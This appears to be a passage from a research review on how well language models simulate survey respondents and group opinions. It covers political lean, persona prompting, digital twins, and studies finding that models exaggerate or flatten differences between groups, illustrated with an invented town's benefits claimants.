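Nguyen and Ahmad tested how wording affects a model's position on the cultural map, using 30 versions of the instructions in neutral, friendly and combative tones. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in Tao and colleagues' study. In 25 of 29 rewordings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable.

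For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added the spread of answers across repeated runs to the spread across wordings, then divided the sum by the spread between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so in those cases the noise was larger than the differences between models. Adding the two spreads is a cautious choice that tends to overstate the noise, but the repeated runs probably understate it for commercial models, whose randomness the researchers could not fully control.

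### What survives the objection

Choosing answers uniformly at random cannot easily explain a consistent political lean, because it would favor liberal and conservative positions about equally and put a model near the middle. Aldahoul and colleagues found the base models roughly there, with positions at least as mixed as the median voter's, so those models may have been doing little more than guessing. They had to exclude the base version of Mistral Nemo because it chose the first option on every question. They tested the post-trained models with the options in both orders, and these models landed near strong Democrats. Their lean is therefore probably real, although its exact size depends on the questions and the prompt.

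The cross-national lean also holds at a coarse level. GPT-4o was 4.10 units from Jordan, and no model in Nguyen and Ahmad's study moved more than 2.4 units when the tone changed, so wording alone is unlikely to make its default answers match Jordan's. Their noise ratio also compares models only with one another. If every model gave nearly the same answer, far from Jordan's, the small spread between models would make the ratio high even though the lean was clear. Fine distinctions, such as whether a model is closer to Finland or to the Netherlands, are unreliable. Khan and colleagues likewise say their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

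The cause of the cross-national lean is less certain. Tao and colleagues suggest it may come from the English prompts, the training text or the values of OpenAI's American staff. Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English and left open whether other languages would change the result, but translation had little effect in Wedgwood and colleagues' study, so English prompts are unlikely to be the main cause. Training on a region's language does not guarantee a local outlook. Nguyen and Ahmad's three Qwen models, which Alibaba trained heavily on Chinese text, leaned toward self-expression like the other models. They could not place AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, because it refused to answer about national pride. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion. Refusals like these remove the questions on which societies differ most.

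The rankings of groups within a country are the weakest of these results. OpinionQA is not good evidence that a model represents widowed people worse than married people, or that it represents Black Americans well. Scores also exist only for groups that a survey has identified and sampled in sufficient numbers. OpinionQA's 60 groups are defined by region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status, religion, politics and income. They do not include disabled people or any combination of traits, such as being old and poor. The designers in the invented town could reasonably expect a default answer on a contested political question to lean liberal, but they would have no score for how far it was from the views of disabled claimants.

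## Opinion surveys answered in the role of a group member

The lean in a model's default answers would matter less if designers could get other views by asking the model for them. Supporters of simulated respondents argue that they can, because a model trained on web text has learned the outlooks of many groups and a persona prompt can elicit whichever one the user names. Researchers test this by taking real people's survey records, prompting a model to answer as each person, and comparing its answers with the ones those people gave.

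### The argument from algorithmic fidelity

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, made the strongest early case for simulation. They argue that a model contains many biases, some favoring a group and others hostile to it, each resembling the outlook of some part of the population, rather than the single bias usually assumed to affect everything it writes. They define algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those within human groups. A model with high fidelity could also answer as members of groups defined by several traits, such as Black immigrants or female Republicans. They do not claim that it could reproduce a particular person's answers.

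Argyle and colleagues ask for repeated evidence that a model meets four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the persona's main characteristics from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the persona in form, tone and content. Ideas, demographics and behavior should be related as they are in human data. They set no numerical threshold for any of the four.

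Their method also offers a reply to the audits of training text. A group that wrote little of the web has little influence on default answers, but a researcher can prompt for that group as often as its share of the real population requires. Argyle and colleagues call this silicon sampling. The estimate for a whole population is then:

share who agree = sum over all groups of (group's share of the population × share of the group that agrees, according to the model)

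Suppose a third of the claimants in the invented town are blind. If 60% of blind claimants and 15% of the others want to keep confirmation by phone, the true overall figure is 30%. If blind claimants wrote only 4% of the relevant training text, a model that followed the text's proportions would estimate about 17%. In silicon sampling, a third of the simulated claimants answer as blind people, which raises the estimate to 30%.

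The correction depends on the model giving the correct figure of 60% for blind claimants. If it learned about them mostly from sighted people's writing and gives 15% for them too, the estimate will be 15% whatever the proportions of blind and sighted claimants in the sample. Silicon sampling can therefore make up for a group's small share of the training text, but not for text that misrepresents the group. Argyle and colleagues accept that fidelity has to be tested for each subject and group.

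### What GPT-3 reproduced

Argyle and colleagues tested the largest version of GPT-3, a base model. For each participant in several American surveys, they wrote a short first-person backstory with details such as race, sex, age and ideology, and had the model continue it.

One survey asked people for four words that describe Democrats and four that describe Republicans. Answering as a strong Republican, GPT-3 described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. Researchers then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists without knowing who or what had written them. The judges thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% expected by chance.

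The task suits a language model unusually well because it involves reproducing stereotypes of political parties, which are abundant in web text. A model could do well without any information about what Republicans or Democrats want for themselves.

A harder test used the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020, which ask people how they voted. Each backstory contained up to ten facts about a respondent, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". Its completions gave a Republican vote share of 39.1% in 2012, compared with 40.4% in the respondents' own answers. The shares were 43.2% and 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% in 2020. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before the 2020 election.

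The next table compares the answer GPT-3 chose for each respondent with the answer the respondent gave. The correlation estimates how strongly the two sets of either-or answers are related, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

| Respondents | Agreement, 2016 | Correlation, 2016 | Agreement, 2020 | Correlation, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 0.92 | 89% | 0.94 |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 1.00 | 97% | 1.00 |
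| Weak partisans | 74% | 0.71 | 82% | 0.84 |
| Pure independents | 62% | 0.41 | 53% | 0.02 |
| White | 85% | 0.91 | 89% | 0.94 |
| Black | 96% | 0.87 | 94% | 0.81 |
| Hispanic | 90% | 0.93 | 83% | 0.88 |
| Little interest in politics | 75% | 0.75 | 81% | 0.83 |

These results are impressive for a 2020 model not trained to predict votes. Among the three racial and ethnic groups, agreement is highest for Black respondents. But about nine in ten Black voters chose the Democratic candidate in both elections, so a program that answered "Democrat" for everyone in this group would have come close to the same agreement.

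Much of the success probably comes from the backstories, which stated each person's party and ideology. Calling oneself a strong Republican strongly predicts one's vote. Pure independents have no party to predict from, so the model had to rely on ideology, race, age, churchgoing and the other details, and in 2020 it did little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists expect independents to be hard to predict, since they are the most torn between the candidates and the least interested in politics. That is a fair defense of GPT-3, but it doesn't help a design team, because a persona prompt for a disabled claimant usually contains her age, sex and disability, and nothing that predicts her view on the design question as well as party predicts a vote.

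In their last test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven questions from the 2016 study and had it predict the twelfth. They then measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that GPT-3's associations differed from the human ones by 0.026 on average. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in this average, so individual pairs could be further off. Still, GPT-3's answers generally reproduced which associations were strong and which were weak in the human data.

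Argyle and colleagues conclude that researchers can use simulated samples to try out question wording and generate hypotheses before they pay for human participants. They add that someone must first establish the model's fidelity on the topic, as they had done for American politics.

### Averages that match while relationships differ

Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, ran a similar test on ChatGPT. They built personas from real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 election studies and had ChatGPT adopt them to rate various groups on a feeling thermometer, a scale from cold to warm feelings. ChatGPT's average ratings were close to the real ones, so a researcher who checked only averages would have found little wrong.

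However, ChatGPT's ratings varied less than people's do. *Out of One, Many* used a base model, whereas ChatGPT was post-trained, and Santurkar and colleagues had found OpenAI's post-trained models far more one-sided than its base models. Post-training could plausibly have reduced the variation, although *Out of One, Many* and the ChatGPT study also used different questions and prompts. *Plausible but Not Valid*, an August 2026 audit of simulated survey respondents, still lists a restricted range of answers among the main failures.

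Bisbee and colleagues also ran the same regressions on the simulated and the real ratings. A regression estimates how an answer changes with one characteristic while the others stay the same. The two sets of estimates often differed. This matters when a design team wants to know who needs something, not just how many people do. For example, the town's designers might ask whether blind claimants distrust the online form more than sighted claimants of the same age and income. A model could get the average level of distrust right and still get the difference between these groups wrong.

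ChatGPT's answers were also unstable. Small changes in a prompt's wording altered the spread of the ratings, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. A change that large in a human survey may reflect a shift in opinion, but a commercial model's answers may change because the company updated it for unrelated reasons. A team that repeated its simulated survey after redesigning the form could easily mistake the effect of such an update for a reaction to the redesign.

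### Pew's digital twins

The Pew Research Center, whose polls supplied the questions for OpinionQA, has also tested whether AI can simulate survey respondents. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, September 30, 2026) compares the answers of digital twins with those of the Pew panelists they represent. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

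This study gives a team deciding whether to use simulation now stronger evidence than the earlier ones, because the models are recent, each twin had a real panelist's profile, and Pew had high-quality human answers to compare with the twins' answers. The researchers looked separately at topical questions, factual knowledge, and how the results change with the choice of model. They published their prompts and the full list of profile variables, so others can repeat the work.

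The errors for Republicans fit what Aldahoul and colleagues found in default answers, where even the most conservative models were on the Democratic side. Naming a group in the prompt may reduce that lean without removing it. In OpinionQA, the default answers of both OpenAI models compared earlier scored slightly higher for Black Americans than for white Americans, but Pew's twins did particularly badly for Black adults. A model's default answers can evidently be close to a group's average opinion even when its answers in the role of a group member are far off, so a team can't use scores for default answers to show that role-played answers are accurate.

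According to Smith and colleagues' chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), the twins made some answers look nearly universal. A model that assigns a group's majority view to every member leaves out the minority who disagree. The twins also exaggerated differences between groups, but *Necessary for What?* (2026), a November audit of simulated survey respondents, found that models make groups look too much alike.

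Pew Research Center has a stake in the result. Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods and innovation, told readers that Pew interviews only real people and has ethical and scientific concerns about replacing them. Pew might therefore be quicker to publish a failed simulation than a successful one. But its conclusion agrees with those of researchers with no stake in polling, and it published its prompts, so readers can check whether it tested the models fairly.

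### Small groups and large errors

Verasight has a more direct commercial interest, since it sells surveys of real people. Its first report, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* by Morris (2025), compared several models with human respondents on questions such as approval of Donald Trump. The average error ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. For the main demographic groups, Morris found an average error of about 8 points.

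Errors were much larger for some groups. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), a summary of the report, gives errors of up to 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump and 30 points for Pacific Islanders. The technology news site Futurism quotes Morris's conclusion that errors within groups were too high to trust synthetic samples to represent key groups. About 3% of people also answered "don't know", which the simulated respondents almost never did. In design research, that answer can be useful because it may mean that a question made no sense to the person.

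The figure for Pacific Islanders is uncertain because they make up well under 1% of the US population. A nationally representative survey of 1,500 adults would probably include fewer than ten of them. With ten respondents, the margin of error on a percentage near 50 is about 31 points, so a perfect simulation could appear to be 30 points off by chance. The same survey would include nearly 200 Black respondents, for a margin of about 7 points, so a 15-point error is unlikely to be due to chance. For very small groups, the data can't show whether a model is accurate.

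The shortage of real answers from small groups could get worse. *Plausible but Not Valid* warns that companies may publish simulated answers as equivalent to human ones, and that later models may then train on them. Data presented as human would then contain the models' errors, so comparing the models' answers with it would no longer reveal those errors. Small groups would have the fewest real answers to check the simulated ones against.

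*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Persona prompts estimated each group's answers no better than simply assigning every group the survey's overall average. This baseline is the most useful standard for judging subgroup error.

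A model can fail this test even when it is right about whether a group wants something more or less than others do. Suppose that 40% of all claimants in the invented town want a paper form, and 50% of blind claimants do. Designers who assumed that blind claimants were like everyone else would be wrong by 10 points. A model that gave 65% when answering as blind claimants would be right that they want paper more than others do, but wrong by 15 points.

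The overall average comes from real respondents, so this standard favors the survey over the model, and a team with no survey couldn't apply it. But many teams have general data on their users and turn to a model for the groups that the data cover poorly. Ratto's comparison is the relevant one for these teams, and it suggests that the persona prompt adds more error than information on average.

The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Benefits claimants often belong to several of these groups. On some questions, the models erased group differences in access to services and other aspects of lived experience, the differences the town's designers would most need to see. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so designers can't use one model's errors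 as a guide to correcting another's.

### Whether a fuller record helps

Supporters of simulation can reply that most of these tests gave the model too little information about the person it was simulating. A person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, or a long interview in her own words, should leave less for the model to fill in from stereotypes. Toubia and colleagues (2025) note that most research has simulated generic personas defined mainly by demographics, and describe digital twins of individual people as a particularly promising alternative.

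The accuracy figures for twins do look better. Park and colleagues' interview-based twins, described earlier, predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own. Toubia and colleagues also report results from Twin-2K-500, a dataset of about 2,000 people's answers to some 500 questions. Twins based on it matched 72% of people's answers, or 88% when measured against people's own consistency. The ratio of these figures means that participants repeated only about 82% of their own answers, so no twin could be expected to match them all.

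Neither figure shows whether the twins did better than a program that predicts the most common answer for everyone. Ahn and colleagues found that earlier studies lacked this kind of comparison.

An average over all participants can also hide poor accuracy for a small group. If 950 of 1,000 twins reach a relative accuracy of 86%, but the other 50, the twins of disabled people, reach only 66%, the overall figure is still 85%. A design team that cares about disabled people would need the accuracy for those 50, and even that figure would be uncertain with so few people.

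More recent tests have been discouraging. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a Pew study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the panelists they were modeled on, even though they had those panelists' profiles.

In Verasight's *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns had GPT-5 reason in writing before answering. They gave it each respondent's demographics, then added, step by step, official records of whether the person had voted and the person's answer to one attitude question. These additions did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. This result doesn't refute Park and colleagues, because one attitude question provides far less information than a two-hour interview.

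Verasight later built the strongest simulation it could and described the results in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* The simulation still failed in systematic ways when Verasight broke the results down by group. Overall results can hide such failures because opposite errors in different groups cancel out, as they did for the three imaginary models of the invented town's claimants. Simulating more people would not help, because every extra respondent would repeat the model's errors about the group.

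*Plausible but Not Valid* suggests why extra details can do harm. It changes a single demographic field in a profile and measures how far the models' answers move. Every field affected the answers, and the human data did not support some of the resulting differences. A person's religion may have nothing to do with how she wants to confirm a benefits claim, but a model given her religion may answer differently anyway. Each added field can introduce this kind of error, unless the record also contains something that corrects it, such as the person's own view on the matter.

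For underrepresented groups, digital twins also have a practical limit that better models would not remove. To build a twin of a disabled claimant, a design team needs a disabled claimant who has answered survey questions or been interviewed. The team must therefore recruit the same people whose absence made simulation attractive. After the interviews, twins might help the team explore follow-up questions, but it will already have learned much of what it wanted to know. Existing panels don't solve this problem, because groups that are scarce in research samples have few records from which to build twins.

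### Familiar questions and new ones

Nearly all of this evidence concerns politics, which is probably where simulation works best, because people write about it constantly, pollsters publish results by race, age and party, and party membership predicts many opinions. Verasight concludes that its strongest simulation can recover the broad pattern of partisan opinion on a narrow set of prominent political questions, but fails on almost everything else. Verasight's earlier *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, which compared simulated answers with 2,000 interviews on a range of topics, also found simulation better suited to political research than to other subjects.

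Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated surveys of 14 Senate races in the 2026 midterms with averages of real polls. The election results could not have been in any model's training data. The simulated surveys missed the margin between the two main candidates by 8.3 points, while the poll averages missed it by 6.4, using a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. The gap is modest, and the real polls were not very precise either. Simulation can come fairly close to real polling for a whole state when the web discusses the candidates and parties at length.

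Morris and colleagues found that simulated answers could approximate real answers to the most common poll questions but failed on most new ones. Design questions are seldom ones that pollsters have already asked. Before the town's designers draw up a form, nobody has polled claimants about it, and no claimant has written about using it. The designers could still ask a model to answer as a blind claimant and get a fluent opinion of the third page. Verasight describes simulated answers as "predictions, not measurements of public opinion", and here the model would be predicting reactions to something no blind claimant has seen.

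The best argument for using simulation in early design despite these errors is that early design can tolerate more error than election polling. A team deciding whether to offer a paper form might make the same decision even if its estimate of how many blind claimants want one were off by 15 points. But a team that tolerates large errors needs some idea of their direction, and the studies provide little basis for predicting it. The models' errors varied by topic, group and model, and tended to be larger for the disadvantaged groups that the team knew least about.

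## Whether models make groups look too alike or too different

Two experiments from 2026 disagree about whether models exaggerate or shrink the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, July) reported that models exaggerate them, while *Necessary for What?* (Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku, November) reported that models shrink them to about a fifth of their real size. Both teams checked simulated answers against those of thousands of real people, so neither result is easy to dismiss. The disagreement makes it hard for a design team to correct for a model's errors. If the team knew that the model doubled every difference, for example, it could halve them.

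### The case for exaggeration

Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey. Each prompt described one real respondent by characteristics such as age, sex and education. The American profiles also included the person's party and political views, and the international ones included the country. The model chose a single answer in one version of the prompt and gave a percentage for every option in the other.

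The researchers first checked whether the models did better than simple statistical methods. Their main baseline was a lookup table built from half of the real respondents. To predict an American's answer, it finds people with the same education, race, sex and political views and returns their most common answer. If it finds fewer than 20 such people, it matches on education and race alone, and if there are still too few, it uses everyone. The researchers also trained two standard prediction methods, logistic regression and a random forest, on the characteristics in the prompt.

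The lookup table predicted 58.9% of the American answers correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at best tied with it, and logistic regression beat both with 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table got 38.8% right, while models that chose a single answer got 17.0% to 24.9%. Giving partial credit for near misses narrowed the gap, but no model overtook the table. But the table needs real answers to the same question, which a team designing something new won't have.

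The researchers then measured how strongly a person's group predicts the answer. For this they used eta-squared, the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups rather than within them:

eta-squared = variation between groups ÷ (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Suppose the invented town asks blind claimants and an equal number of claimants with limited mobility whether they want a paper form, and 60% of the blind claimants and 40% of those with limited mobility say yes. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the overall average is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. Eta-squared is 0.01 ÷ 0.25 = 0.04. A claimant's group explains only 4% of the variance because many people in both groups disagree with their group's majority.

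The researchers' stereotyping index is the model's eta-squared minus the human one, so a positive index means the model treats group membership as a stronger predictor than it is among real people. The index was positive for every model with both prompts. In the most extreme case, Americans' political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real answers about confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in simulated answers. For a question about whether women should stay at home, the figures were about 10% and 60–69%. Larger models did not do better. When the models gave percentages, the median index on the American questions was 0.10 for Sonnet and 0.06 for the smaller Haiku.

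These typical values are much less certain than the extreme cases. The index requires ordered answers, and only three of the ten American questions have them. The human figures also come from the whole survey, while the models answered for only about 100 respondents per question. If 100 people are split equally among seven political categories, eta-squared will average about 0.06 even when politics is unrelated to their answers, because small groups differ by chance. The researchers' checks for the effects of repeated testing, overlapping respondents and survey weights don't remove this bias. Chance may account for a good part of the median, though it can't produce 67%.

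Chen, Zhu and Zheng also estimated how exaggeration would affect a team choosing a target segment, the group to build or advertise something for first. When Sonnet gave single answers, the typical gap between the most and least favorable groups was 2.3 times the real one on the American questions and 2.5 times on the international ones. Sonnet picked the wrong group in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the international ones. In 28% of the international cases, it showed a gap of at least 25 points where real groups differed by 10 or less. For Haiku and the larger Llama, that figure reached 41%.

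The small samples probably inflate these rates too, and picking the wrong group matters little when the groups are nearly alike. But one spurious segment is far too large to be chance. It comes from a survey question about whether the government or people themselves should be responsible for making sure everyone is provided for. Real answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while simulated answers differed by 74. The designers in the invented town could easily ask a similar question and might then write separate versions of the benefits form for graduates and everyone else.

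### The case for flattening

Wang, Shan and Ku used two sets of survey answers. In one, 1,000 members of Pew's panel answered 63 questions about economic inequality, and in the other, 1,513 Americans answered 27 questions about national identity. Their prompts gave 15 facts about each person, such as income, religion and race or ethnic origin, along with the person's answers to eight other questions, but left out party and ideology. The main tests used 11 models that anyone can download, and they also ran three commercial models on the Pew questions.

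They read the probability that each of the 11 models assigned to each option and averaged it over the members of a group. They then compared every pair of groups whose real respondents differed by at least 5 points, leaving out differences that could easily be due to chance. This left about 1,280 differences in the Pew data and 1,270 in the national identity survey. For the median model, the median simulated difference was 0.21 times the real one in both surveys. For a logistic regression given the same information about each person and trained on other respondents' answers to the question, the figure was 0.74 in the Pew data and 0.55 in the national identity survey.

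The models did better on people's circumstances than on their attitudes. The median model reproduced 76% of the Pew differences in matters such as debts and savings, but only 22% of those in views on government and inequality. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%, respectively. The researchers sorted the questions by their wording and call the analysis exploratory, but reclassifying a few debatable questions would not close the gap between 76% and 22%. This is a problem for designers who want to know what people value, since values are closer to attitudes than to circumstances.

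Models understated differences by religion and ethnic origin the most. In the Pew data, the median model's typical gap between religious groups was 0.63 times the real gap on questions about circumstances, but it disappeared on questions about attitudes. In the national identity survey, differences by ethnic origin shrank to 0.01 times their real size.

The models also got the direction of some differences wrong. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven of the 11 models made atheists more likely to say so. Six models made Americans of Mexican origin less likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American, although among respondents they were more likely to. Across all 11 models, almost half of the simulated differences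 by ethnic origin that were large enough to count were in the wrong direction.

The researchers also tested whether the remaining group differences came from people's earlier answers or from the labels in their profiles. To do this, they shuffled the profiles. Suppose Ann is blind and Ben is sighted, and each has already answered eight questions. The model sees Ann's answers under Ben's profile, and Ben's answers under someone else's. The researchers then sort the predictions twice, first by the profile in the prompt, which counts Ann as sighted, and then by each person's actual group, which counts her as blind. If group differences appear only in the first sorting, they come from the label.

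The simulated differences between groups depended mostly on the profile in the prompt. When predictions were grouped by that profile, the median model reproduced 36% of the real differences in the Pew data and 25% in the national identity survey. When they were grouped by respondents' real attributes, it reproduced 12% in both. In the Pew data, for example, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. The simulated difference was 51 points between the two income labels but 2 points between people who really had those incomes. The regression's predictions also depended on the labels, but they reflected real attributes more than the median model's did, reproducing 27% of the differences in the Pew data and 15% in the national identity survey when grouped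 by those attributes.

A common way to validate synthetic users is to check whether they reproduce known differences between groups. This experiment shows that a model can pass much of that test without using what individuals have said. If the town interviewed 20 blind claimants and turned them into digital twins, the twins might still mostly give the answers of a generic blind person. More data on each person may not prevent this, since Wang, Shan and Ku cite a study in which twins with hundreds of earlier answers behaved much like twins based only on demographics.

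### Why the two results differ

One possible explanation is that the two teams recorded the models' answers differently. Suppose a model gives yes a 52% probability when it answers as a blind claimant and 48% when it answers as a claimant with limited mobility. Both answers lean the right way, but only slightly. Averaging the probabilities would show a difference of just four percentage points between the groups, while recording only the most likely answer would show every blind claimant saying yes and every claimant with limited mobility saying no.

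| Paper form (invented figures) | Blind: yes | Limited mobility: yes | Gap as a share of the real gap | Eta-squared | Stereotyping index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real claimants | 60% | 40% | 1 | 0.04 | – |
| Model, likeliest answer only | 100% | 0% | 5 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Model, averaged probabilities | 52% | 48% | 0.2 | 0.0016 | −0.04 |

The same model now exaggerates the difference fivefold or shrinks it to a fifth. Wang, Shan and Ku averaged probabilities, and they warn that drawing one answer per respondent might enlarge the small differences they found. They note that Pew, whose digital twins exaggerated group differences, used single answers.

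Chen, Zhu and Zheng recorded single answers, but not necessarily the most likely ones, because they left some randomness in the models' choices. A model with a 52% chance of saying yes should have said yes only about half the time. Single answers would exaggerate the difference only if the model's probabilities were already lopsided.

The exaggeration also persisted when the models gave percentages. Sonnet's median index rose from 0.081 to 0.104 on the American questions and fell from 0.107 to 0.103 on the international ones. The larger Llama's index fell from 0.136 to 0.054 on the international questions, so the answer format affects the result for some models. The researchers don't explain how they computed eta-squared from percentages, so these results are somewhat uncertain. If they had reduced each set of percentages to its average, every blind claimant in the example would score 0.52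 and all the others 0.48. Eta-squared would then be 1 because nobody would differ from the rest of their group, even though the model had hedged. The researchers say the measure captures the full spread within each group, so they probably avoided this problem.

Language models exaggerate differences between parties whether researchers record single answers or sample from the models' answer probabilities. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) used two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, and drew answers at random according to the probabilities each model gave them. In three American surveys, the simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 1.8 times the real one, and party explained 2.5 to 4.3 times as much of the variation in answers as it did among real respondents. That second ratio reached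 7.6 for GPT-6.1 Sol, a commercial model that had to give single answers.

Hedging is also a doubtful explanation for the flattening. When Wang, Shan and Ku gave the models only the eight earlier answers, between 22% and 51% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match those of the whole sample. Adding the profile lowered that share by less than 1 percentage point for the median model. A model that hedged evenly could hardly be off by 51% unless most people agreed on nearly every question. At least some of the models must have put most of their probability on answers that people seldom gave, and a model that favors the same wrong answer for everyone also makes groups look alike.

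Both studies tested a version of Claude Haiku, which allows a rough direct comparison. Wang, Shan and Ku could not read Haiku 5.5's probabilities, so they asked the model to state them, much as Chen, Zhu and Zheng had done with Haiku 4.5. The differences between groups in Haiku 5.5's answers were still about a fifth of their real size, although Wang, Shan and Ku treat these results only as a guide to direction. Something other than the answer format must account for much of the disagreement between the two studies.

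The earlier answers in the prompt are probably not the cause. When seven of the models were tested without them, they reproduced 40% of the Pew differences and 34% of those in the national identity survey, about as many as with the answers included.

The choice of characteristics is a more likely explanation. The most extreme exaggerations on the American questions involved political views, and Bang and colleagues measured party. Wang, Shan and Ku left political views and party out of the profiles and found the worst flattening for religion and ethnic origin. Web text constantly links party to opinion, so a model may learn to exaggerate that link, while it has less information to use when predicting what Catholics think about retirement income. This doesn't explain why education had such a large effect in the World Values Survey, where the prompts did not mention politics.

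Models also differ around the median ratio of 0.21. On the Pew questions, they ranged from 0.01 for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.85 for Gemma 4 31B, with GPT-6.1 Terra at 0.64. In all five families that Wang, Shan and Ku tested at two sizes, the larger model reproduced more of the real differences between groups. Sonnet also had a higher stereotyping index than Haiku, so more capable models may simply respond more strongly to labels. That would reduce flattening on some questions and increase exaggeration on others. Two sets of models tested on different questions can't establish this, but a team should not assume that upgrading to a more capable model will fix both errors.

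The two teams also measured different things. Wang, Shan and Ku looked only at pairs of groups that really differ, so their results could not include differences that exist only in a model's answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng included questions on which real groups barely differ, where almost any simulated difference is an exaggeration. One model could easily make both errors. In the invented town, its answers might fail to show that blind claimants want a paper form more than others do, and might show a disagreement about confirming claims by phone that doesn't exist. The simulated differences would then be about the right size on average but appear on the wrong questions.

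Eta-squared can rise without any change in the gap between groups if answers within each group vary less. Suppose two groups of claimants rate the new form on a scale from 1 to 5, with averages of 3.2 and 2.8 and a variance of 1.96 within each group. The variance between groups is 0.2² = 0.04, so eta-squared is 0.04 ÷ 2.00 = 0.02. A model might get both averages right but answer 3 for 80% of each group, with the rest answering 4 in one group and 2 in the other. The variance within groups would then be 0.16, and eta-squared would be 0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 0.2. The stereotyping index would show exaggeration even though the ratio of the gaps would be exactly 1.

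When a model understates the variation within groups, the differences between them can look exaggerated. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews studies of simulated participants and reports that effects are larger on average than in people, while answers vary less. Bang and colleagues found both patterns together in their simulations. Within each party, Gemma's answers had about 60% of the human spread, and GPT-6.1 Sol's had 41%.

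Between them, the two experiments give good evidence that models exaggerate differences in party and political views. For attitudes by religion and ethnic origin, the evidence suggests that models, at least the open ones, flatten the differences between groups and sometimes reverse them. Neither experiment covered disability, so the designers in the invented town have no grounds for increasing or reducing the differences between blind and sighted claimants in a model's answers.

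### What training does to the spread of answers

The loss of variation within groups seems to begin in post-training. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed one model from its base version through several rounds of post-training, then trained it further on survey answers. This fine-tuning should help if the model only lacks examples of what people say. The September study used six World Values Survey questions and respondents from 12 countries, described in profiles of about 60 words that included each person's religion, trust in others and position on the two axes of the cultural map.

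The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of real answers, so 1 is ideal. The five Western countries are Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The other seven are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Version of the model | Answers predicted correctly | Spread, all | Spread, Western countries | Spread, other countries |
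|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferred answers | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| The same version, fine-tuned on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The first round of post-training halved the spread and barely improved accuracy. It also opened a gap between Western and other countries that the base model did not have. Fine-tuning on real survey answers then raised accuracy by 8 points but reduced the spread again. For Nigeria, only 11% of the human spread remained, compared with 87% for Great Britain. Ziaei suggests that countries like Nigeria may be scarce in the training text, but did not measure this.

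Accuracy and spread conflict because people with the same profile can give different answers. If 60% of people with a profile say yes, a model that always says yes for that profile will be right more often than one that says yes 60% of the time. Training that rewards correct predictions therefore pushes the model toward each profile's most common answer. Always giving a country's most common answer would have been right 63.2% of the time, more often than any of the models, but would have shown no variation within countries.

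A model that gives one best guess per profile therefore inevitably loses some of the spread in people's answers. Ziaei calculated that even an ideal predictor, giving the average answer for each profile, would keep about 31% of that spread. The fine-tuned model kept much more than that for Western countries but less for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, where it missed differences between people that their profiles could have predicted.

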